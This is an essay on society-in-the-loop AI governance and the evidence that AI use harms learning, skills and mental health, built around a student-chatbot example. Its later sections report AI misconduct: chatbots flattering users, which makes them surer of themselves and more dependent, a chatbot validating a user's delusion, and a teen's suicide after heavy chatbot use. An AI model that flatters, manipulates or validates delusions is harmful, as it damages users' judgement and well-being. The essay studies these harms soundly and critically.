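# Society-in-the-loop governance and collective responsibility for cognitive well-being

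## What society-in-the-loop governance means

Society-in-the-loop governance is a way of overseeing artificial intelligence in which the public and its institutions set the values and trade-offs that AI systems must respect, then check whether the systems comply. Iyad Rahwan, a computer scientist then at the MIT Media Lab, proposed it in an essay on Medium in August 2016. He was writing about algorithms that affect whole populations, such as the software that steers millions of self-driving cars or chooses the news millions of people read. Ten years later the phrase appeared in the literature on whether digital tools weaken attention, memory and reasoning, where it refers to the idea that people's ability to think for themselves is partly a collective responsibility, much as public health is.

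### The human in the loop

Rahwan built his proposal on an older idea from engineering, the human-in-the-loop system, in which a person monitors an automated process and can correct or stop it. Engineers have studied this arrangement for decades as supervisory control, in which a computer runs the process from moment to moment while one or more operators give it occasional instructions and continually receive information from it. The usual example is a pilot watching an autopilot. In machine learning, anyone who marks an email as spam is a human in the loop, because the filter adjusts in response. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, distinguishes these systems from human-on-the-loop systems, where people supervise from a distance and step in only when needed, an arrangement that scales better.

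Rahwan was more interested in humans who regulate a machine than in those who improve its performance, for example by marking spam. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017), the fuller version of his essay, gives the human regulator two functions. The first is to catch misbehaviour. A credit-scoring system may reject an adult because somebody typed the wrong age, and a person who looks at the applicant's photograph may spot the mistake. The second is to be accountable. A person who bears the consequences when the system harms someone has a reason to prevent the harm. A programmer who works on a car's software for years is also in the loop, though it is a much slower loop than that of someone at a control panel.

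Suppose millions of students use a chatbot for their schoolwork. A teacher who notices a wrong explanation of photosynthesis in a transcript is catching misbehaviour. A manager at the company who must answer for dangerous advice the chatbot gives a fourteen-year-old is the accountable person. Even if both do their jobs perfectly, that doesn't settle what the chatbot should do when a student asks it for a finished essay.

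A student with a deadline wants a finished essay, but the teacher wants the student to write it. A pupil who has just arrived in the country and barely knows the language might learn a lot from a good model essay. Parents disagree with one another, and the company may earn more if students come back every day. Nobody has made an error that someone else could catch, and neither the teacher nor the manager has the standing to settle the matter for everyone.

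Rahwan thought human-in-the-loop control was insufficient for systems with broad effects because it doesn't settle whose values the supervisors should apply. It suits goals that nobody contests. Everyone on a plane wants it to land safely, for example, so the pilot needs skill and no further mandate. Human supervisors would also be too few and too slow to oversee millions of conversations a day, but the disagreement over values is the main problem, since it would remain even with an unlimited supply of experts.

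### Adding a social contract

Rahwan defined society-in-the-loop (SITL) governance with a formula, "SITL = HITL + Social Contract", where HITL stands for human-in-the-loop. The social contract is an idea from political philosophy, where writers from Thomas Hobbes onwards argued that a government's power is legitimate because the governed consent to it in return for the order that lets strangers cooperate. Rahwan thought that some algorithms had in effect come to govern parts of social and economic life, whether or not a government operated them. He therefore proposed an algorithmic social contract, an agreement among the people an algorithm affects about what it may do and who gains or loses from it.

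Before such a contract can exist, society must resolve trade-offs between values, such as security against privacy or one notion of fairness against another, and agree on who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens. In Rahwan's example of the driverless car, someone must decide how to divide the safety gains between passengers and pedestrians. The student chatbot raises both issues. Values conflict because a chatbot that keeps months of a pupil's work could detect that the pupil has stopped trying, but only by holding a detailed record of a child's mistakes. The chatbot also creates a distribution problem if confident students get a free tutor while struggling ones lose the practice they most needed, and a good privacy rule would not fix that.

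In ordinary politics, citizens express their expectations through elections, opinion polls, civil society groups and the press. They don't decide the details, but they can replace the people in charge. Rahwan wanted comparable channels between the public and its algorithms. He accepted much of the journalist Walter Lippmann's argument that lay people cannot judge technical policy, but replied that experts still cannot dictate what a society should value. His wording seems to have shifted toward values too. The P2P Foundation's *Society in the Loop*, apparently a repost of the original essay, describes building society's "judgment" into algorithms, while the 2017 paper refers to its "values". This small change is useful because values give others a standard for deciding individual cases, so the public doesn't have to decide each one itself.

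The analogy with government is limited because students and parents cannot vote out a chatbot company. Acting alone, they can at most stop using the product, which is hard if the whole class uses it. Rahwan's contract can be enforced only through public regulation and industry standards that reflect what the public expects, with somebody overseeing both. *Society-in-the-loop*, published online in *Ethics and Information Technology* in August 2017 and in the journal's 2018 volume, ends with a call to build the necessary institutions and tools, which did not yet exist.

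### Three gaps, and a loop to close them

Rahwan attributes their absence partly to a cultural divide over stating values. Lawyers, ethicists and legislators are good at seeing when a system violates a principle, but they cannot always state the principle in a form that an engineer can use. For example, "Students should learn to think for themselves" is a good principle but too vague to program. Should the chatbot hold back an answer until the student has tried? Does half a careless sentence count as trying? Does the rule still apply if the student is thirty and wants help with a cover letter? If the public doesn't answer these questions before the product ships, an engineer will have to, probably without thinking of it as a political decision.

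Another gap is in quantifying externalities, the costs or benefits that fall on people other than those who make the choice. If a car's software favours the passengers, who paid for it, the risk moves to pedestrians. The chatbot's externalities are more diffuse. A girl who writes her own essays may slip down the class ranking when everyone else's essays improve overnight. Teachers spend their evenings redesigning assignments. Employers rely on diplomas that may no longer certify what they used to. The student who uses the chatbot also loses practice, but that loss isn't strictly an externality, since it falls on the person who chose to use the tool. Rahwan warned that externalities are hard to measure when they arrive through long and indirect chains of causes. The path from homework help at fourteen to poor judgement at thirty is one such chain.

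Even with good data, people must still bargain over what it means. Rahwan compares this to setting a speed limit. A limit of zero would end road accidents but also driving, so regulators look for a tolerable limit and keep adjusting it. Likewise, a chatbot that refused to help with any schoolwork would neither harm nor improve anyone's essay writing. But a chatbot embodies thousands of design choices, while a speed limit is one number, and Rahwan points out that a system that learns from experience may drift from the trade-off its makers chose.

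The remaining gap is in verifying compliance. Engineers cannot always describe their systems' behaviour in terms that a lawyer or an ethicist can compare with an agreed standard. Even "fairness" has many mathematical definitions. Suppose the agreed standard is that the chatbot must support learning, and the company reports that 80 per cent of its replies to homework requests included a guiding question. Even if accurate, that figure would not show that the chatbot supports learning, because a student can skip a guiding question when the full answer is right below it. Rahwan preferred to judge systems by what they do rather than by their source code.

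Closing the loop means connecting these steps so that the results go back to the people who set the terms. Rahwan describes this in software terms, saying that society should be able to program, debug and monitor the contract. For the student chatbot, a public consultation might conclude that pupils under sixteen should get hints before answers. The education ministry and the companies would turn this into a testable rule, such as two hints before any full solution, and the companies would change their models. Outside testers would then pose as pupils and send in several thousand homework requests, while schools measured what pupils could write without the chatbot. After a year, the results might show that unassisted writing held steady but that many dyslexic pupils gave up on the tool. That finding would go back to the public, which could relax the rule for those pupils or decide that the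 loss is acceptable.

The publisher Tim O'Reilly had already described a similar idea, called algorithmic regulation, which involves knowing the desired outcome, measuring it in real time, adjusting the rules, and periodically checking whether the rules are any good. Rahwan agreed with these steps but added that knowing the desired outcome is itself a hard problem, which he uses the social contract to address.

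The standard also changes over time. Rahwan observed that technology changes what a society finds acceptable, as smartphones changed expectations of privacy, and that some of these changes may be irreversible. A generation that has always had chatbots may see nothing wrong with letting them write essays. Regulation can also have unintended effects. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*, a description of research on society-in-the-loop, lists whether over-regulating adaptive systems may backfire as a question to study. For example, students who find the approved chatbot tiresome may switch to one that writes the essay for them.

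### From supervising machines to looking after minds

Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) brought the phrase into research on thinking in *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*. They reviewed 937 papers, on technologies from television to generative AI, chosen because they deal with harms. As a scoping review, it maps the field without grading the quality of each study. Society-in-the-loop appears in only one sentence, among the closing recommendations. They write that such an approach "emphasizes collective responsibility for cognitive well-being", and they want transparent AI tools and widespread training in recognising manipulative design to support it.

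Žnidarič and colleagues define neither cognitive well-being nor manipulative design. Cognitive well-being has no settled definition, but a workable one is being able to attend, remember, reason and judge for oneself, free of compulsive or delusional patterns of use. A person can have it and still rely on tools all day. Manipulative design, also known as dark patterns, means features of an interface or a conversation that steer people against their own interests, such as endless scrolling and unpredictable rewards. In the student chatbot, it might be a plea to stay when the student says goodnight.

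The review uses two further terms throughout. Bandam (2025) explains cognitive offloading as the delegation of mental tasks to external tools or systems, which includes everyday acts such as writing a shopping list. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through disuse. Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues in Poland, whose work features in Shaastra's *Your brain outsourced*, reported a possible case among experienced doctors, whose rate of detecting suspicious growths in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28 to 22 per cent after they had begun to use AI routinely. A fourteen-year-old who has never built an argument unaided has not yet acquired that skill, and so cannot lose it. Žnidarič and colleagues treat this failure to acquire a skill as a separate risk for the young, and it is a more serious risk than deskilling in the case of the student chatbot.

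The sentence on society-in-the-loop has eight citations, which make the idea look like an established doctrine. Rahwan doesn't appear in the reference list at all. Most of the eight are about how technology affects thinking. George, Baskar and Srikaanth (2024), in *The Erosion of Cognitive Skills in the Technological Age*, worry that critical thinking and problem solving deteriorate from lack of use. Siemens, Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues (2022), in *Human and artificial cognition*, discuss how AI enters learning, sensemaking and decision making, and the review cites the same work elsewhere to support a call for human-in-the-loop design. Others deal with search engines and new ideas, or with chatbots and cognitive health. None has society-in-the-loop in its title. Judging by their subjects, they support parts of the proposal, chiefly the fear of lost skills, and the reviewers seem to have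 combined those parts under this name themselves.

The phrase has also broadened in meaning since Rahwan's proposal, in which society supervises machines. In the review, society is responsible for the condition of people's minds as well. Under Rahwan's version, the student chatbot is a success if it keeps to the agreed rule about hints, whereas under the review's version it is a success if students can write an argument without it. The chatbot could follow the rule exactly while students' writing still gets worse, because they paste the hints together or because the school has stopped setting essays.

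The shift should not be overstated. Rahwan was already partly concerned with people's minds, since his examples included news filters that influence the political beliefs of millions, and an algorithmic social contract could include a clause about thinking skills. But the wider meaning adds duties that supervising algorithms cannot fulfil. Teaching people to recognise manipulation, for example, is work for schools and public bodies, and would be worth doing even if no chatbot were manipulative. The wider meaning also raises a worry about liberty, because "collective responsibility for cognitive well-being" could include telling an adult how much of her own thinking she ought to do, which is very different from telling a company what its product may do.

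Rahwan could more or less assume that the public was capable of supervising AI, despite Lippmann's doubts. But Žnidarič and colleagues describe a possible spiral in which people who offload their thinking lose competence and confidence, and then offload more. If anything like that happens on a large scale, chatbots will already have weakened the judgement of some of the people who must judge them. That would be a reason to set the terms for chatbots early.

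The review's sentence omits the bargaining. It has no counterpart to Rahwan's two matters for agreement, and it doesn't say who would decide or who would pay. It appears under the heading of public health and awareness, while a separate paragraph on policy and governance, which recommends codes of conduct and rules on acceptable use, doesn't contain the phrase. Society-in-the-loop governance of cognitive effects, as opposed to an awareness campaign, would have to restore Rahwan's contract.

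### Society as a level of design

A third version comes from human-centred AI, a school of design that aims to strengthen people's abilities rather than replace them. In *An intelligent sociotechnical systems (iSTS) framework*, Xu and Gao (2024) cite Rahwan directly and make society-in-the-loop the top of four levels. They start from Eric Trist and Kenneth Bamforth's mid-twentieth-century research on British coal mines, which found that new machinery had upset the miners' working relations and morale. Trist and Bamforth concluded that one cannot optimise the technical side of a workplace separately from the social side. Xu and Gao think that AI designers have mostly attended to one user and one system at a time, and want them to work on organisations, ecosystems of interacting systems, and society as well.

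For the student chatbot, the individual level is the conversation on the screen. The organisational level is the school, including its timetable, marking and homework rules. At the ecosystem level, the chatbot interacts with other software, perhaps a plagiarism detector that flags phrasing the chatbot suggested. The social level includes privacy law, unequal access to AI education, and what people expect an exam grade to mean. Designers can get the conversation right and still fail if schools reward fast, polished homework above everything else. Xu, writing alone two years later, says that society should actively participate in shaping AI rather than passively receive the results. He also lists the erosion of skills through offloading among the risks of generative AI, so his version can easily accommodate the review's concern.

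Xu and Gao's version is weaker on conflict. Its aim is "joint optimization", which requires some agreement about what counts as better, whereas Rahwan began from the lack of that agreement. If two groups of parents want a product to embed opposite values, the design team needs a decision from outside. Xu and Gao leave open whether the social level should only supply requirements for designers or should itself be designed, and in 2026 Xu still listed turning the idea into working methods as future work. Their version does add a reminder that the rules for a chatbot are only part of what determines how students use it.

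All three versions would keep the oversight that already exists. Rahwan's formula adds society's role to human-in-the-loop control, and Xu and Gao describe the higher levels as complements to human-in-the-loop design. Existing oversight is still needed because a whole society acts slowly. Rahwan likened its feedback to public comment on legislation, which takes months or years. If the chatbot tells a student at midnight that a dangerous dose of some drug is safe, public consultation will come too late to help. The engineers' safeguards have to work, or a person on call has to step in, or the student has to doubt the answer and ask someone else. The public decides beforehand what the safeguards must achieve and who is responsible for a failure, and afterwards it finds out whether they worked.

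## Judging the evidence that AI use harms thinking

Rahwan's loop cannot start without some knowledge of the harm. If pupils are not harmed when a chatbot gives them finished essays, there is little to bargain over, and requiring the student chatbot to give two hints first would inconvenience them for no benefit. The claim that "AI harms thinking" also covers several different problems, such as a pupil learning less algebra, a doctor losing a skill, or a teenager depending on a chatbot for company. Researchers have good evidence for some of these and very little for others.

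### A review that went looking for harm

Žnidarič and colleagues first searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, by keyword. They then used software to follow citations in both directions and screened the results by hand until they found hardly anything new. Of the 937 papers they kept, 584 were empirical and 353 were reviews or theoretical papers. Only 21 of the empirical papers dealt with AI, while the other 563 dealt with older technologies such as television and smartphones.

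At one stage, the AI search had produced 329 papers. The reviewers excluded 242 of them in the final sorting, mainly because their claims of harm had no data behind them or repeated claims made elsewhere. Much of the apparent research on AI and the mind therefore consists of papers citing one another's concerns.

The reviewers deliberately selected for evidence of harm, and they describe the result as an upper bound on the risk, not a weighing of harms and benefits. Their review can help identify possible harms, but it can't show how safe AI use is overall. They also did not grade the studies, so a questionnaire filled in by eighty students counts as much as a year-long trial.

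The typical study in the collection had about a hundred participants. All 21 AI studies took place at a single time, though two had parts that lasted some weeks. Most were cross-sectional, meaning researchers measured people once and looked for associations. The studies also relied heavily on self-reports, which are unreliable here because people who have just used AI tend to misjudge how much they have learned. The search ended in August 2025, so the collection includes no experiments from 2026.

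Žnidarič and colleagues derive from this material what they call the "efficiency-atrophy paradox", in which tools that improve performance in the short run often undermine what people can do unaided in the long run. For example, a search engine finds a fact faster than memory does, but the person who looked it up retains less of it. The proposed mechanism is that the brain saves energy by passing work to the tool, and that the unused ability declines once this becomes a habit. Testing this idea requires measuring people both with the tool and after it is taken away, because almost any AI would look beneficial from the first measurement alone.

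The reviewers warn that adults may lose skills and that young people may never acquire them. There is less AI research on the second danger because the AI studies in the review dealt almost entirely with adults and university students.

Age is only a rough guide to who is still learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) classifies a person's state in a particular field, so a professional learning unfamiliar software counts as still forming that skill, while a student may be using a skill she already has. According to the paper, companies' usage logs mostly cover skilled workers and don't show who is learning what, while controlled studies mostly cover novices and don't show how whole populations behave over years.

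### Learning with a tool that gives answers

The best-known experiment on learning took place in a large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested nearly a thousand pupils in mathematics and reported the results in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) describes the procedure. In each of four ninety-minute sessions, the teacher gave an ordinary lesson, the pupils practised, and then they sat an exam without laptops, books or notes. One group practised with textbooks and class notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which looked the same but had hidden instructions, written by teachers, to give hints instead of answers. Both the practice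 and the exam counted towards pupils' grades.

Pupils with GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher than those with textbooks during practice, but 17 per cent lower in the exam. Pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher in practice and about the same as the textbook group in the exam. The tutor version avoided the harm but produced no detectable gain in the exam, although its users believed they had done better. Users of GPT Base thought they had learned as much as everyone else.

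The chat logs suggest a simple explanation. Most pupils with GPT Base just asked for the answer and copied it, even though the answer was right only 51 per cent of the time. The tutor version both gave hints and had the correct solutions to work from, so the experiment cannot show which of the two protected the pupils. A regulator would need to know this before making hints compulsory. The study also covered only one subject in one school, over a few lessons, when chatbots were still a novelty.

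Wrong answers from AI do not explain all the harm, because it also occurs with better models. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) used the much stronger GPT-5, gave it the solution to every problem, and still found harm. They asked 354 Americans to solve fraction problems online. Some had AI help with the first twelve problems and then lost it without warning for the last three, while the rest worked without AI. On the last three problems, the AI group got 57 per cent right and the control group 74 per cent.

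That gap probably overstates the effect. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. These rules removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, because a weak participant could pass with the AI's help. Liu and colleagues noticed the problem and ran the experiment again with 667 people, screening everyone with an unaided test first. The gap shrank to 71 per cent against 77, or a fifth of a standard deviation. That is a small effect, but it appeared after a session of only about fifteen minutes.

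The evidence for their claim about persistence is weaker. In the first experiment, the AI group skipped 20 per cent of the final problems and the control group skipped 11 per cent. In the second, the AI group skipped 10 per cent and the control group 7 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants lost no money by skipping, and some may have skipped out of annoyance at losing the AI's help. A further experiment, on reading comprehension, had results in the same direction as the experiments on fractions.

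In the second experiment, people who said they had used the AI mainly for answers did worst, at 65 per cent. Those who asked for hints got 76 per cent, almost the same as the control group. Participants who had the AI but said they never used it got 89 per cent, far above the control group, although neither group had any help. The most likely reason is that abler or more determined people chose not to ask, even though a pretest of three easy problems found no significant difference between the groups. The same kind of self-selection could explain why those who asked for hints did well, so their results do not show that hints are safe.

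These experiments mostly measure missed practice. By the time of the final problems, the control group had worked through eleven or twelve fractions, while many in the AI group had let the AI do them. The scores could differ even if nobody had become worse at fractions. "Atrophy" is a misleading word for this, although a pupil who misses practice every day for years still has a serious problem.

Adults learning at work show the same pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the group that coded by hand averaged 67 per cent, a difference of about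 three-quarters of a standard deviation. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, which is worrying because people need that skill to check what an AI has written.

The AI group was not significantly faster either, because some members spent up to eleven minutes composing questions. But everyone in that group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people working by hand ran out of time. Four developers who left all the coding to the assistant finished quickest and averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 per cent, and two who had it write the code and then asked it about the result averaged 86 per cent. With groups this small, the differences can only suggest a hypothesis.

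The size of the effect is also uncertain. An earlier pilot with 20 people found an effect more than twice as large, as small studies often do. In the first pilots, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, which suggests how hard it has become to find a control group. Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so the experiment did not test whether the AI users caught up later. Anthropic sells coding assistants and had nothing to gain from the result, which is one reason to trust its direction.

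Other experiments found no harm, or a benefit. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI help raised people's scores in a game while they had it, but made no reliable difference in the rounds afterwards. Those who had done best with the AI tended to do worse without it. AI users who thought aloud on at least 40 per cent of their turns did beat the players who had never had AI, but nobody had assigned them to think aloud. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, hints written by ChatGPT produced learning gains of 17 per cent in mathematics, against less than 2 per cent with no help. The learners got prepared hints and had no chatbot to ask for the answer.

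Laboratory sessions do not show what pupils do at home. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform during the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. Nobody assigned pupils to use AI, so the researchers compared problems that a chatbot can solve easily with problems that it finds harder, and supervised pupils with unsupervised ones. If pupils start to finish the chatbot-solvable problems faster, but only when unsupervised, AI is the likely cause. The study found that pupils spent less time on such problems and learned less. FutureEd, an education think tank, cautions that a single study cannot establish how much pupils use AI for schoolwork or how much it harms them.

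The wider literature is mixed. Although their interest is in harm, Žnidarič and colleagues cite a large meta-analysis in which ChatGPT improved learning overall, though results tended to worsen with prolonged use. Another meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant difference between short and long interventions. Whether the harm builds up over time is therefore unsettled, and this is probably the most important question for a government deciding about AI in schools.

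### Losing a skill one already has

The Polish colonoscopy study is the main evidence that AI can erode an established skill. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises it for specialists. The 19 doctors studied had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared only examinations that these doctors did without AI, 795 from the three months before their hospitals introduced it and 648 from the three months after. The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or a cancer fell from 28 to 22 per cent.

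Comparing two periods leaves room for other explanations, such as a change in the patients or the season. But the later group contained more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so the doctors should have found more adenomas. This makes the decline more convincing, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients. However, Zhou points out that the study did not report how long the doctors took to withdraw the instrument. Doctors look for growths during withdrawal, and a doctor who hurries will miss some. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

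*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* mentions a prospective trial, one that follows participants from the start, in which doctors neither improved nor declined. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which reports a prospective trial, describes the evidence on both learning and deskilling as scarce.

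Even if the doctors did get worse, their patients may be better off as long as the AI stays switched on. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI and 36.7 per cent without. Budzyń, Romańczyk and their colleagues, who ran the Polish study, suggest that if using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, some of the apparent advantage of AI in such figures may come from that decline.

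People who fear lasting damage to the brain often cite a 2025 study of essay writing by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, which Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) describe in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*. Over four months, 54 adults each wrote essays in three twenty-minute sessions. Those who used a chatbot were worse at quoting from their essays immediately afterwards, and recordings of their brain activity showed weaker connectivity during the task. Only 18 volunteers came back for a further session in which they swapped methods. Kosmyna and colleagues called the result "cognitive debt", which suggests a lasting harm. But weaker connectivity is roughly what anyone would expect while a machine writes the essay, and Jolakoski and colleagues conclude that the AI studies so far do not establish a decline that persists after people stop using the AI.

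### Loneliness and flattery

The working definition of cognitive well-being includes freedom from compulsive and delusional patterns of use, so the evidence must also cover chatbots used for companionship. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reports the largest experiment on this. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT every day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

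Voice conversations seemed at first to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text did, but the advantage faded among heavy users. Across all the groups, people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. This doesn't prove that chatbots cause loneliness, although many accounts treat it as proof. The researchers assigned the type of conversation but left the amount of use largely to the participants, and lonely people may well talk to chatbots more. Every group used a chatbot, so the experiment also cannot show whether four weeks of ChatGPT left the average person better or worse off.

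Sycophancy is easier to study, because researchers can change how flattering a chatbot is and keep everything else the same. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) is a think tank that works on the governance of new technologies. CFG's *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* cites a comparison in which language models affirmed users' feelings and judgements about 45 per cent more often than people did in similar situations, even when human judges thought the user had behaved badly. This figure doesn't show how the flattery affects users.

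*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In one of them, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering version became surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. This last finding is the most troubling, because a company that wants satisfied customers can't rely on them to complain about flattery. However, the experiments measured intentions immediately after the conversation, and nobody yet knows whether the effect lasts until the next day or persists after a talk with a candid friend.

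### The technology-panic objection

Researchers gave similar warnings about television, video games and smartphones, and many of those warnings now look mistaken. Critics who call them technology panics have a strong case, and Žnidarič and colleagues report most of the evidence for it.

In a 2020 survey of meta-analyses, Markus Appel and colleagues found that the overall effect of digital media on cognitive performance was often trivial, and that fears of widespread "digital dementia" were vastly overstated. Other factors may explain much of even this small effect. Children whose parents have less education tend to spend more time on screens and to score lower on tests, so a simple comparison can wrongly attribute their lower scores to screens. The association often shrinks once researchers adjust for parental education and the home environment, and in several studies it disappears. It also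 tends to shrink when they account for stable traits such as personality and intelligence.

Causation can also run the other way. Children who already have trouble paying attention are more likely to end up in front of a screen, perhaps because their exhausted parents need a break. Journals also prefer striking results. One famous finding was that a smartphone reduces its owner's working memory merely by lying on the desk. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Douglas Parry found that this effect was highly susceptible to publication bias and often indistinguishable from zero.

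A sceptic can fairly add that research on AI use is at the stage smartphone research was at when that finding became famous. The studies are few and mostly small, and the best-known review of them looked only for harm. Its researchers also rarely cite the older work on screens, so they may well repeat its mistakes.

The objection has much less force against the experiments on learning. Bastani and colleagues decided which pupils got GPT Base, so neither the pupils' parents nor their existing study habits can easily explain the result. Publication bias remains possible, but several teams have now found the same pattern with different tasks and models. A sceptic would do better to accept these results but deny that they are alarming. Pupils who copied from a classmate would also do badly in the exam, and nobody would call that a crisis of cognition. This seems right as far as it goes. The experiments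 establish that copying answers from an AI is a poor way to learn, but they don't show that people's general ability to think is declining. The original objection keeps nearly all its force against the claims about loneliness and lost expertise, which depend on comparisons between non-randomised groups.

CFG replies that averages are the wrong measure. Screen-time averages, for example, combine people with very different vulnerabilities who use very different features, and the same product may help some and harm others. Suppose a chatbot has a million users and 1 per cent of them suffer a severe decline of one standard deviation. The average falls by a hundredth of a standard deviation, which an ordinary study would never detect, yet ten thousand people are seriously harmed. If a fifth of the other users gained a twentieth of a standard deviation, the average would hardly change.

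CFG goes too far in claiming that a small average effect is mathematically inevitable whether or not serious harm is occurring. A severe harm to a third of users would certainly show up in the average. The arithmetic also can't prove that a harmed 1 per cent exists, since it would hold for a product that harmed nobody.

CFG cites individual cases as evidence that such harms exist. Sewell Setzer III, aged fourteen, died by suicide after months of intensive conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. According to legal filings, he had become dependent on it and withdrawn from other people. A 2026 case report describes a woman with no psychiatric history who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot, which had repeatedly validated the idea. CFG concedes that causation is hard to establish in such cases. More than a billion people use AI, and some of them would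 have fallen ill without it. Individual cases cannot show whether AI use has increased that number.

Answering this question would take detailed records of individual users over time, which the companies hold. CFG says that social media platforms' internal analyses found serious harm to particular groups, especially adolescent girls, while the platforms told courts that the published research was inconclusive. If AI companies behave the same way, the lack of published proof will be weak evidence of safety. It is weaker still because so few technical researchers are looking for harm. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from the leading AI conferences of 2025 and found ten on threats to cognition and mental health, none of them about deskilling. A keyword search will miss some papers, but it is very unlikely to have missed thousands.

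### Grading the alleged harms

The panic objection and CFG's reply are both partly right, and which matters more depends on the harm. The grades here rate the evidence, not how serious the harm is. "Strong" means several randomised experiments broadly agree, and "moderate" means at least one supports the claim but leaves an important gap. "Weak" means the evidence is observational, mixed or anecdotal, and "very weak" means the claim is mainly theory.

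| Alleged harm | Main evidence | Main weakness | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| People learn less when AI gives them the answers | Bastani and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and Shen and Tamkin all found lower scores without AI | Tests came soon after practice; the effect varied in size, and one game experiment found none | Strong for the short term |
| People overestimate what they have learned with AI | Pupils in the Turkish experiment misjudged their own learning | Few experiments compare belief with performance | Moderate |
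| Flattery makes people surer of themselves and less willing to make amends | Cheng and colleagues' two experiments | They measured intentions, immediately afterwards | Moderate |
| People give up sooner after using AI | Liu and colleagues | The overall difference was not significant in the better-designed fractions experiment | Weak to moderate |
| Young people never acquire basic skills | Short experiments, and the platform data in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* | No experiment has followed pupils for years | Weak, though plausible |
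| Experts lose skills they already have | The Polish colonoscopy study | Nobody randomised the periods, and a prospective trial found no decline | Weak |
| Chatbots make people lonely or dependent | Heavier users in the OpenAI and MIT experiment were lonelier and more dependent | Lonely people may use chatbots more | Weak as to cause |
| Chatbots worsen delusions or suicidal thinking in vulnerable people | Case reports and lawsuits that CFG describes | Nobody knows how often it happens, or how often it would have happened anyway | Weak, with very grave stakes |
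| AI use causes lasting decline in the brain | Theory, and brain recordings made during essay writing | Jolakoski and colleagues found no study that establishes it | Very weak |

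## Deciding when the problem needs collective action

There is good evidence that pupils learn less when AI gives them the answers, at least over the short term, but it doesn't show that anyone should interfere. People often make bad choices about their own time and abilities, and society mostly lets them. The case for a collective decision begins when people who choose separately end up worse off than they would be under a rule they could all have accepted, even counting the rule's burdens. It also requires that nobody is likely to fix the product without pressure, since otherwise the rule would be wasted effort.

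### A class in which everyone uses the chatbot

Suppose a class has 21 students. A student who uses the chatbot gains 5, in time saved and better marks, and loses 3 in skill that she fails to acquire. Her use also harms her twenty classmates by 0.2 each, or 4 in total. She compares 5 with 3 and uses the chatbot, and so does everyone else. Each student then gains 5, loses 3 in skill and loses another 4 because her classmates use it, so she ends up 2 worse off than if nobody had used it.

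A student can't escape the harm by giving up the chatbot alone. She still suffers the harm of 4 from her classmates' use and loses her own net gain of 2, so she ends up 4 worse off instead of 2. Nobody in the class has made a mistake, and telling them all about the harm would not change what they do.

Now suppose that the harm to others is only 1. Everyone still adopts the chatbot, but each student ends up 1 better off, and a ban would take that away. The case for restriction fails even though every student still loses 3 in skill, so even conclusive proof of the skill loss would not show that a rule is needed.

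People generally adopt a tool when it benefits them more than it harms them. Universal adoption does damage when the benefit to each user is smaller than the harm to that user and to others combined. If the benefit is 5 and the harm to the user is 3, universal adoption does damage when the harm to others exceeds 2. If the harm to the user were 6, a well-informed student would refuse the chatbot on her own. She might mistakenly think it was 3, and the experiments on learning suggest that this kind of mistake is common. The obvious first step would then be to tell her.

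Part of the harm of 4 to other people could come from competition for rank. Suppose that only 1 of a student's gain of 5 is time saved, and the other 4 comes from overtaking classmates in the marks. When everyone uses the chatbot, nobody moves up, and each student has lost 3 in skill to save 1 in time. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) includes this kind of arms race among the harms that AI users impose on one another, along with each user's small addition to the risk of a widespread failure and the gradual loss of a population able to check what AI produces. A school could probably measure the arms race, but the other two harms would be much harder to measure.

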